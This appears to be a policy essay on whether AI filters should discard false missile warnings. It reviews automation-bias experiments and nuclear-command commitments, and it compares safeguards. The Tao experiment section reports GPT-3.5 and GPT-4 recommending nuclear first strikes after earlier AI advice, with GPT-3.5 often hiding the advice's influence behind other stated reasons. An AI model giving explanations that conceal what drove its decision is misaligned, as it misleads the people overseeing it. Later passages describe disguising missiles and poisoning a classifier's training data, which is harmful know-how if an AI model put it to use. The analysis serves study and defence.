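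The researchers tested three hypotheses. The first was that cadets would show more automation bias than the public, because officers feel pressure to decide quickly and may know little about how AI fails. The second was that cadets would show less, because West Point teaches them about AI and they expect to use it in combat. The third was that cadets would show less algorithm aversion than the public.

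Kahn and colleagues tested for bias and aversion using only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. The table gives the main results.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Rounds in which people switched to a wrong AI answer | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) | 20 of 516 (3.9%) |
| Estimated chance of switching when the AI was wrong (95% interval) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1) |
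| Rounds counted as algorithm aversion | 718 of 1,592 (45.1%) | 229 of 516 (44.4%) |

The data contradict the first hypothesis and support the second. After adjustment for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI, the cadets were 10.5 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice (95 per cent interval about 3 to 18 points). The interval makes the direction of the difference fairly certain but leaves its size unclear.

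The second and third rows differ because they seem to use different totals. If 702 people each played five easy rounds and got AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there would be about 1,560 rounds with AI advice, close to the 1,592 in the table. The second row therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The third row leaves out those rounds, which roughly doubles the rates.

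The third row still includes rounds where the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch. To estimate c, the chance that a person corrects the software's mistake, we have to leave those rounds out too. If participants were as accurate in the easy rounds as in the practice rounds, the public gave in to wrong advice about 35 per cent of the time (18.2 divided by 0.52) and the cadets about 11 per cent (8.3 divided by 0.77). That makes c about 0.65 for the public and 0.89 for the cadets. The cadets' figure is probably a little too high, because the real rounds were harder than the practice rounds.

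Kahn and colleagues found no difference in algorithm aversion and counted this as evidence against the third hypothesis. But their figures of about 45 per cent can hardly be rates of aversion. A person can reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong. If cadets got 23 per cent of easy rounds wrong, as they did in practice, and half the advice was right, they could have rejected correct advice in at most about 12 per cent of rounds. A figure of 44 per cent makes sense only if it includes rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed on the right answer from the start. If so, the experiment did not really test the third hypothesis, and it does not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that aversion was more common than bias. They do acknowledge that a person may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

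Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped the cadets do better, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets had a higher average AI background (0.41 compared with 0.25), but AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that learning about AI made the difference. This result also fits poorly with the earlier survey, although the new analysis seems to have tested only for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a peak in the middle.

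Skill is a simpler explanation. The cadets, unlike most of the public, could recognise the aircraft, so they had better reason to keep their first answers. The model allowed for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were 72 per cent male and attended one American academy, while the public sample was 43 per cent male and came from nine countries. The public took the survey in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay does not matter, because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. They are right about the task, but three years of using chatbots could have changed how people respond to an AI adviser.

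Cadets switched almost equally often for the AI and the human analyst (6.5 and 6.1 per cent of rounds), so they showed no special trust in machines. They switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was not (4.6 per cent). (These rates come from the paper's text. Its summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high for both groups, with no explanation.) Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. It was reasonable for cadets to believe the description, but it was false, since both kinds of adviser were wrong half the time. Cadets who are swayed by a claim of thorough testing might also trust a missile-warning filter more after hearing that a study had "proved" it discards no real events.

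### A simulated nuclear crisis

The third study is closer to missile warning. In *AI-nuclear integration*, a post on the discussion website Effective Altruism Forum, Tao summarised two experiments from an undergraduate thesis. No journal had peer-reviewed the work, though Tao mentioned possibly continuing it and seeking publication.

In the first experiment, 113 people each read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators, such as a sudden silence in North Korean communications. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

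One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment, which they believed came from a language model trained on military data but which Tao had prepared. For one of these groups, the assessments roughly matched the outcomes of the first four crises. For the other, one of the four assessments was absurdly high for a crisis with little risk. In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the supposed AI assessment put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike. This put the two groups in a position like Petrov's in 1983, when a machine reported an attack that other evidence made unlikely.

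| Group | Struck first in the fifth crisis | Probable number of people |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI right in all four earlier crises | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |
| AI badly wrong in one earlier crisis | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |

The last column contains the only whole numbers that fit the percentages and add up to 113. Reliable AI advice raised the share of people who struck first by about 23 percentage points, but because the groups were so small, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 3 to 40 points. The advice very probably had an effect, but its size could be anywhere from slight to very large.

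The AI based its assessment on the same 25 indicators that participants could read. Someone who had seen it succeed four times might reasonably think it interpreted the indicators better than they did. But four successes are weak evidence, since an adviser that was wrong half the time would be right four times in a row about once in 16 attempts. The experiment also had no group with a human adviser. Tao acknowledged that participants might have followed a credible human just as readily, in which case the result would not be specific to automation.

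Tao also tested a remedy by letting people see the AI fail during training. Participants who had seen a failure struck first about as often as those without AI, and the AI did not significantly raise their estimates of the risk. The result is promising and fits the evidence that people who repeatedly encounter an alarm's misses become good at catching them. But the sample was so small that the true first-strike rate after seeing a failure could still be up to about 14 percentage points higher than without AI. Participants also saw the false warning within minutes of the earlier failure, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect would last for months.

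A second difficulty with the remedy is that participants who had seen the failure may simply have stopped listening to the AI, rather than learned to compare its advice with the indicators. Either would prevent a strike in the fifth crisis. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need another crisis in which the AI correctly warned of a danger that was hard to see in the indicators, because participants who had stopped listening would miss it.

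In the second experiment, Tao gave the same crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each model ten times per condition. Without AI advice, neither model chose to strike in the fifth crisis. After four good assessments, GPT-3.5 chose to strike in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. In five of GPT-3.5's nine strikes, its explanation did not mention the AI's advice and cited the warning data instead, although the same data had led to no strikes without the advice.

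These models are now old, and ten runs of one model are not comparable to ten different people. Tao states in the opening summary that both models launched weapons more readily than humans, but after correction for multiple comparisons, the difference between GPT-4 and humans was not statistically significant. The experiment is still relevant to anyone who wants to use one program to check another's warnings. If the second program is given the first one's conclusion, it may repeat the mistake and give a plausible reason that hides its source. Tao recommended running such programs in parallel without passing output between them.

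### Whether the results apply to trained crews

None of the participants was a warning officer on duty. The cadets were students, and only about 9 per cent of Tao's participants had any connection with the armed forces. Nobody faced consequences for a wrong answer, and the cadets received course credit for finishing the survey, however well they did.

Some evidence suggests that people with expertise and a reason to care show less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. In all four studies that did not find it, specialists did tasks that fitted their work. Three further studies with specialists and realistic tasks found much weaker bias than the rest. Most of the stronger results came from people on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, who earn more by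 finishing quickly. These counts are rough, since the survey's subgroups add up to ten studies with bias, not nine, and a small study can miss a bias that exists. Expertise also does not always protect people, as the pilots who shut down a healthy engine showed.

Motivation may matter less if checking is hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The easy aircraft rounds required only a comparison with a guide, and Tao's participants had all 25 indicators in front of them. Checking a missile warning can take much more effort, so an officer might correct fewer mistakes than a student, even if the officer cares far more about being right.

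These studies differ most from real warning work in how often the machine was wrong. It was wrong about half the time in the aircraft experiments, and even the more reliable AI in Tao's experiment was wrong in one crisis out of five. Under the earlier assumptions about the Space Force's filter, only about one "false" label in 27,000 would be wrong, and an officer might see a wrong one every two years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If that holds for warning crews, two years of correct labels from a good filter would lower c below anything a survey of a few minutes could measure.

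Tao listed reasons to expect either more or less bias in a real crisis. Officials might try harder when lives are at stake, and they might be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. But they would also be under more stress, might face thousands of indicators instead of 25, and could have trusted the system for years. In a warning centre, only the extra effort helps much to reduce bias, because the crew assesses the threat and does not decide whether to launch. Reluctance to use nuclear weapons could even make a crew more willing to accept that an alert is false.

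The cadet study is the best of the three for judging what military people might do, and its estimate of c, about 0.89, is encouraging. But the estimate is unsuitable for calculating how many missiles a filter could lose, because the cadets had just practised the task, had enough information to find the right answer, and received so much bad advice that checking it was worthwhile.

### Believing a false warning and believing a false all-clear

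Tao's experiment measured how many people believe a false warning of attack, but the danger with a false-alarm filter is that people will believe a false all-clear. Much of the concern about AI in nuclear command is that people will believe false warnings. For example, the conference paper *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026) warns that AI advice may push decision-makers towards aggression.

In the aircraft experiments, the AI could call a friendly aircraft an enemy or an enemy aircraft friendly, and the main results combine the two errors. Separating them would be a simple first test of whether people accept a false all-clear more readily than a false alarm. The cadets made only 20 such errors, too few to split by type, but the nine-country survey should contain about 10,000 easy rounds with wrong AI advice.

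The closest experiment to a false-alarm filter appears to be one from the US Navy, in which St. John, Smallman and colleagues (2005) had 27 experienced Navy users monitor a crowded airspace in a simulated air-defence task and respond to serious threats. An earlier conference version, *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays* (2004), describes an algorithm that continuously rated each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. A dimmed symbol is a mild all-clear, because it directs attention elsewhere but leaves the aircraft visible. Feher's *GeoPlot Declutter Interface Usability Evaluation* describes a related experiment that compared medium and high thresholds for dimming.

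An experiment of this kind can measure c only if the algorithm sometimes dims a real threat and the researchers count how often users respond to it anyway. It is unclear whether anyone has done this with missile-warning crews and a label that wrongly calls a launch false. Without a published test, any estimate of how often crews would accept a false all-clear is a guess.

Officers may accept false all-clears more often than false warnings. In Tao's simulation, following the AI meant starting a nuclear war, and nearly a third of the group with the reliable AI still did it. An officer can accept a false all-clear by doing nothing. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, so the officer may also expect less blame. However, the students in Manzey's chemical plant experiment rarely dismissed an alarm without checking it.

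An all-clear also agrees with what officers already have good reason to believe. In the first example, one warning in 1,000 is real. If an officer sees sensor data that are 50 times as likely with a real missile as without one, the chance of a real missile is about one in 21 before the filter labels the warning. The filter's "false" label is 95 times as likely for a false alarm as for a real threat, so it reduces that chance to about one in 1,900. A "real" label would instead have raised it to about one in two. These figures assume that the officer and the filter do not tend to make the same mistakes.

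An officer who accepts the "false" label here has therefore reasoned correctly about the probability, even if the missile is real. Calling this automation bias merely because the label turned out to be wrong would be misleading. Stopping there would still be a mistake, because a one in 1,900 chance that a nuclear missile is on its way justifies another check. Participants in the three studies could call an aircraft friendly or hostile, or decide whether to strike, but they could not ask for more evidence.

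Researchers could adapt Tao's design to study this. They would make the indicators in the last crisis alarming, have the AI report a 3 per cent chance of attack, and let participants accept the assessment, ask for another check or report a threat. Participants would need to see a long series of correct all-clears before that crisis. The training would also have to show the AI dismissing a real attack, which is a filter's most dangerous mistake. Tao's participants saw the AI exaggerate a danger, and a crew that had seen only that kind of failure might conclude that the AI errs on the side of caution, and so find its all-clears more convincing.

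## Who should be allowed to discard a warning

Most people who write about AI and nuclear weapons agree that a person should decide whether to launch. They disagree about what software may do earlier, when a warning first appears. Some want it to discard obvious false alarms. Others would let it compare and label warnings as long as a person sees them all. A stricter group would keep AI out of warning systems until engineers have solved its faults.

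Few of these writers directly discuss discarding a warning. Most worry about software reporting an attack that is not happening, so readers have to infer their views on filters from what they write about early warning in general.

### Three positions

The clearest support for removing false alarms by software comes from the US Space Force, which expected its missile-track filter to reduce the number of false events operators see. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on nuclear policy, comes close to this view in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications, which includes the warning system) "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be very useful for early warning and would forbid it only in the decision to use nuclear weapons. He does not say whether software may discard a warning before a person sees it, but his rule would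 allow it.

Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, accepts AI in early warning on stricter terms. Decision-makers must never depend on it alone and must always be able to check its conclusions against independent sources. The warning system must also still work if the AI fails. These terms seem to require that a person see every warning, though Higgins does not say so, because nobody can check a conclusion about a warning they have never heard of.

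Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, takes a similar view. She would have software compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and look for odd readings that suggest a faulty sensor. She also hopes that the Space Force's filter will help operators "rule out false alarms", which implies that the operators would still make the decision. But she doubts that AI understands enough about politics to judge whether a launch is a threat.

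In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, Dumbacher (2025) takes the third position, that early warning should be "off-limits for AI" until engineers can prevent hallucination, in which a program produces false information, and spoofing, in which someone feeds it false data. She points out that no archive of nuclear attacks exists to train such a program. She supports other military uses of AI, including cybersecurity, maintenance schedules and spotting changes in photographs of parked bombers.

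Her rule is less strict than it first sounds, because she also writes that the confirmation of a launch from satellite or radar data should remain "only partially automated". Hallucination is mainly a fault of language models, not of software that classifies missile tracks. But such a classifier can still give a wrong score with high confidence, and her point about training data applies to it fully.

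It is also unclear when Dumbacher's condition would be met. An article on The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that decision-makers in nuclear command need provable guarantees about the worst case, not just good average performance. Such proofs are becoming possible for some kinds of AI. Engineers might prove, for example, that a classifier never labels a track as false if it climbs above 100 kilometres within five minutes. The proof would not cover a missile that stays lower, or one whose detections the older software never joined into a track. If Dumbacher wants a guarantee for every possible attack, the ban she proposes as temporary would never end.

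Part of the ban would also come too late. Participants in a workshop reported by FAS (2025) broadly agreed that AI is already used in early warning and signal processing. They were less worried about outputs that people can check without time pressure than about outputs that support a rapid decision and nobody can check. A filter's log that analysts read the next day is the first kind of output, while a "false" label three minutes after a launch is much closer to the second.

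### Which error is worse

The harm from missing a real attack depends on what a state plans to do with a warning. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023) compare two policies in *Prove It Before You Use It*. Under *launch under attack*, which the United States adopted in 1979, the President can fire land-based missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive. Under *decide under attack*, which they prefer, he can order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proves false. Launch under attack contrasts most sharply with a policy of always waiting for the first explosion before responding.

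| | State that may launch before impact | State that waits for impact |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Could start a nuclear war | Puts forces on alert for nothing |
| Missed attack | May lose its land-based missiles before it can fire them | Loses time to move bombers and protect leaders, but can still retaliate with what survives |

Both errors do more harm in the middle column. A state that may launch before impact therefore has the most to gain from a filter, because its leaders could act on a false alarm within minutes. It also has the most to lose if the filter discards a real warning. A state that waits could survive such a miss more easily, but it needs the filter less because its staff have time to reject false alarms themselves.

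Dumbacher thinks the United States can wait, and that "accuracy should take precedence over speed", because enough American weapons would survive a first strike. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations in which hundreds of missiles in silos survive. If this is right, the shortage of time, which is the main argument for letting software discard nuclear warnings, is partly the result of a policy that a President could change.

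China seems to be moving the other way. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes Chinese work on radars and satellites that would allow a counterstrike before the first warhead explodes. It cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, which found that the engineers worried mainly about misses, unlike American military analysts. Several Chinese analysts hope that AI can tell real alarms from false ones and give leaders more time. Engineers' writings are weak evidence of what the armed forces will do, and the analysis is eight years old. But a military that fears misses most should be reluctant to let software discard anything. A Chinese filter might therefore keep a low threshold and pass on many false alarms, which would make China's missiles safer but put everyone else in more danger.

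Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* generalizes this reasoning, predicting that the more confident a state is that its weapons would survive a first strike, the less likely it is to take risks with AI in nuclear systems.

### Whether software can take account of politics

Petrov rejected the Soviet alarm of 1983 partly because he had an idea of how a war would begin. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, doubts that another officer would have done the same, and thinks people used to relying on algorithms may be even less willing to question one. According to Agahi, the software lacks political context.

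A program can easily be given some context, such as announcements of rocket launches, schedules of exercises and the current alert level of foreign forces. The natural way to use this information is to adjust the base rate. Suppose that one warning in a million is real in calm times and one in 1,000 in a crisis, and that a particular satellite report is 1,000 times as likely if there is a missile as if there isn't. The chance that the missile is real is then about one in 1,000 in calm times and one in two in a crisis. A filter that discarded every report with a chance below 1 per cent would remove this one in calm times and pass it on in a crisis.

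The calculation is correct, but it would make the filter least sensitive at the time a surprise attack would come. Staff at headquarters in Hawaii made this mistake in 1941 without any software. It would be safer to use political context to decide which warnings people examine first, and to leave it out of any rule for discarding them.

People are not reliable judges of context either. Sankaran describes how, during a NATO exercise in 1983, parts of the Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert, but Leonard Perroots, an American general, recommended against raising readiness. A later official review called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". Perroots was right without knowing how worried the Soviet leaders were, so programmers can't derive a rule from his decision, and it gives little reason to expect another general to be right in a similar situation.

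People also judge software by whether it agrees with them. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, report that workshop participants in a simulated nuclear crisis trusted the AI when it supported their views and dismissed it when it did not. The summary gives no counts, so this is more an impression than a measurement. If it holds for warning crews, they would readily accept an all-clear in peacetime, when everyone expects one, but might reject the same all-clear in a crisis, when it could prevent a war.

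### Who gets the time that software saves

Supporters of AI in early warning usually promise more time to think. Horowitz writes that faster detection could "buy back time" for leaders. Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI could greatly reduce the risk of unintended escalation if it allows more time for decisions. Higgins wants states to use AI to gain time for decisions, not to speed them up.

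If filtering software saves time, a commander still decides how to use it. Suppose it saves a warning crew one of the three minutes before their first report. Their commander could let them spend that minute comparing the track with earlier launches, or he could shorten the deadline to two minutes. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. A filter reduces the information but does not stop a commander from shortening the deadline. Richter and Tom mention that a Chinese research director won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

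Even in the best case, faster software gains little time for nuclear warning. It cannot make a missile rise over a radar's horizon any sooner, so the second kind of evidence still arrives about ten minutes after launch. The delayed order that Falcone and colleagues propose would give far more time, because the President could wait for more sensors to confirm the attack, or for the first explosion. They acknowledge that an enemy could fake an attack convincingly on several systems at once, provoke the order and then disrupt communications so that nobody could cancel it. They think the delay and other communication channels make this unlikely to succeed.

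The argument about time is stronger for short-range missiles and drones, where crews have seconds and no policy could give them more.

### An attack that looks like a false alarm

A filter gives an enemy a new way to hide an attack, because the software may discard anything that looks enough like a familiar false alarm. Falcone and colleagues expect a major nuclear power to prefer spoofing that hides real missiles, since this would leave less time to respond. They expect a terrorist group or smaller state to prefer spoofing that creates false ones, since this might provoke a war between others.

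An enemy could hide a missile from a filter by choosing an hour and angle at which sunlight produces false tracks, or by altering the missile so that its track resembles one. Kania notes that image-recognition programs are known to be vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs changed slightly so that the program misclassifies them. A 2026 article by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, as summarised by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, claims more broadly that a very small departure from standard procedure can paralyse or fool an AI system. Orlando accepts AI for intelligence and data analysis but not for launch decisions. His claim is too sweeping for missile tracks, because an attacker cannot alter a missile as freely as a picture, since its motor must burn hot.

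An enemy could also corrupt the training data without hacking anything. He could burn fuel at a remote site every few weeks so that the satellite data resembled a very short launch. American analysts would correctly label each event a false alarm. After retraining on those labels, the classifier would be more likely to reject short, hot tracks from that site, and the enemy could then launch a missile there with a motor that burned for about as long.

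War on the Rocks describes the same trick used on people. An enemy could secretly cause false alarms that embarrass operators and make them reluctant to declare an emergency later. In another of the article's scenarios, an enemy explodes a nuclear weapon at high altitude and persuades American operators that it was a meteorite. The false explanation succeeds because officers already think a surprise attack is very unlikely. Dumbacher's examples of deepfakes (forged video, images or sound) mostly concern leaders who see an attack that isn't happening, but a forger could as easily supply a harmless explanation for a real one, such as a false announcement of a research rocket.

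The two methods would work well together. The software would label a disguised track "false", and an officer who doubted the label would find a news report that supported it. He would think he had two independent reasons to dismiss the warning, although the same enemy had produced both.

An attacker could not be sure that a disguise worked, because he cannot see which tracks the American filter rejects unless he steals the software or its logs. Suppose he launches 200 missiles and thinks the disguise has an even chance of hiding each one. If the chances are independent, about 100 missiles would still appear on the screen. If the disguise depends on something all the missiles share, it hides either all 200 or none, and he would be starting a nuclear war with an even chance that his enemy sees every missile. Other sensors would further improve the defender's chances. Deception is therefore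 a greater danger with a single missile or a weapon aimed at the sensors. The risk of deception is also a reason to keep filtering criteria secret, although secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check them.

### What the existing commitments cover

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." about beginning or ending the use of nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House official, quotes this commitment in the ChinaTalk discussion.

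The promise uses the word "informing", and a missile warning informs the President's decision, so the promise covers at least some of the work of assessing warnings. Summaries can easily omit this. Dumbacher describes the promise as covering decisions to use nuclear weapons or to stop using them, which leaves out the warning stage.

It is much less clear that the promise forbids software from discarding a warning. One could argue that the people who examine the remaining warnings are the humans in the loop, but also that removing a real warning determines what the President will know, and that few actions are more critical. Kania wrote in 2018 that the US military had no full formal definition of "in the loop", and the sentence from 2022 does not give one. The origin of the promise favours the looser reading, because McGuire, who suggested such a commitment while he worked at the White House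 in 2021, wants AI throughout the warning system.

The promise is also only a policy, so a later administration can change it. In December 2025 Dumbacher urged the Trump administration to reaffirm human control over launch decisions.

In November 2024 President Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed that "there should be human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement does not cover how warnings are classified. Vaddi calls it simpler and less expansive than the American policy, and he describes it as the same sentence in two governments' accounts of a meeting rather than an agreement. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published by War on the Rocks, says that a Pentagon handbook divides nuclear command into five functions and lists "situation monitoring" separately from "decision-making". So either country could let software discard nine-tenths of its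 warnings before anyone saw them and still comply with the statement, as long as a person gave the order to launch.

Britain and France have made similar promises about the final decision. Messmer would like every nuclear-armed state to join the US-Chinese statement, but it would still not cover warnings. Horowitz mentions a possible agreement on human involvement in early-warning systems, which would cover them. But governments could not easily check each other's compliance, because they keep their military use of AI secret.

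In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) sees the false report about the Chinese ship as an example of how little a human in the loop may achieve. Isabelle Williams also objects, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI-produced assessments or have too little time to do anything else. With a filter, the problem starts earlier, because a President has no control over a warning that never reaches him.

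### What each safeguard would do

The commitments do not settle who may discard a warning, so protection against a filter's mistakes has to come from how armed forces build and use the filter. The table compares seven safeguards.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Cost in time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log discarded warnings and review a sample | Misses that nobody notices | None for the crew, some hours for analysts later | No published test with missile warnings |
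| Insert test events | Crews who stop checking labels | One check for each test | Unannounced exercises exist, but no published rate of wrong labels caught |
| Judge before seeing the label | Copying the software's answer | Seconds for warnings the crew examines anyway, a full check for the others | Fewer misses in searches for rare cancers |
| Require independent sensors | An error in one sensor or its software | About ten minutes for radar | Decades of use, including the alarms of 1979 and 1980 |
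| Show uncertainty | Labels that look more certain than they are | A few seconds of reading | Milder wording made no clear difference in one experiment |
| Let software lower an alarm but never raise one | False alarms that software creates | Almost none | None found |
| Fail-safe reviews | Faults that arise when systems change or interact | None during an alert | Earlier nuclear reviews, but no published result for AI |

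Random sampling of the log would find very little by itself. On the earlier assumptions about the Space Force's filter, at most two or three of the 62,000 tracks it rejects in a year would be real. Analysts who reviewed a random 5 per cent would find a real one about every nine years. They would do better to look first at the tracks that scored just below the threshold, and to compare the whole log with radar records and other evidence of known launches. A computer can do most of that comparison overnight, but the comparison would miss any launch that no other source had recorded.

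Enough test events would measure c, the chance that a crew corrects a wrong label. If crews catch 18 of 20 staged mistakes, c could reasonably be anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.99. If they catch 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 0.82 to 0.95. A hundred tests a year means about two a week across all the crews, which seems manageable. But if the filter mislabels only two real events a year, 98 per cent of the mistakes that crews find will be tests. An officer who finds a real missile under a "false" label may then assume that it is another test. War on the Rocks reports that rigorous training already leads some nuclear crews to confuse exercises with reality. Supervisors would have to demand the same response every time, stop each test report before it left the building, and reveal that the event was staged only after the crew had reported it.

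Independent sensors have the best record of any safeguard in the table, but new software can weaken them. Richter and Tom warn that Chinese engineers want to combine data from several sensors into one verdict, which may make it hard to tell which sensor detected what. Suppose a warning has a one in 1,000 chance of being real before any sensor data are considered. A satellite then picks up a signal that is 50,000 times as likely with a missile as without one, but a radar that should see the missile detects nothing, which is a fifth as likely with a missile as without one. A program that combines the two correctly will give a 91 per cent chance of attack. An officer who sees only that figure cannot tell that the two readings conflict. If the satellite's signal came from sunlight and the estimate of 50,000 is badly wrong, what the officer most needs to know is that the radar detected nothing.

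Richter and Tom would regard a separate assessment for each type of sensor as a sign that China was keeping its sensors independent. Higgins suggests using several algorithms trained on different sets of data. This helps when the training data are bad, but not when all the algorithms use data from the same dazzled satellite. Requiring sensors to agree is sensible before launching a weapon but a poor condition for showing the crew a warning, because it causes more real threats to be missed.

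Showing uncertainty is easy, and it may matter more further up the chain of command than in the warning centre. Dumbacher notes that an American intelligence agency that analyses satellite images already marks reports containing machine-generated content. Such a mark might have stopped the report about the Chinese ship sooner.

Allowing software to lower an alarm but never raise one would extend Sankaran's proposal for an algorithm that produces arguments for restraint, though he does not suggest this restriction himself. It would prevent the error that Dumbacher and Higgins fear most, in which the software reports an attack that isn't happening. The software could still dismiss a real attack, which is the error a false-alarm filter makes anyway. It should therefore be allowed to show a lower confidence figure beside a warning, but never to remove the warning.

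The restriction is also harder to enforce than it looks, because an algorithm that is only allowed to cast doubt on alerts also makes officers more confident in the ones it leaves alone. Suppose the algorithm marks 95 per cent of false alarms as false, along with 1 per cent of real attacks. If it leaves an alert unmarked, the odds that the attack is real go up by a factor of about 20 (99 per cent divided by 5 per cent). Officers who know the algorithm's record will treat the absence of a mark as confirmation.

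Fail-safe reviews are the broadest of the seven. Williams describes them as comprehensive, independent and periodic examinations of whether nuclear systems are safe from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use, and she wants every nuclear-armed state to carry out a new kind that covers AI. She argues that earlier reviews may have relied on assumptions that no longer hold, for example that engineers can test a system adequately and that it will mostly behave as designed. A review cannot correct a wrong label in real time, but it could reveal that nobody had retested a filter after the software that feeds it changed, or that crews had stopped opening the list of rejected tracks.

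The value of a review would depend on what information the reviewers are allowed to request. For a missile-warning filter, they would need to know how many real launches were in the test data, what happens to a rejected track, and how often crews have caught a wrong label. The US government has published none of this information, and it may not have collected data on how often crews catch wrong labels.
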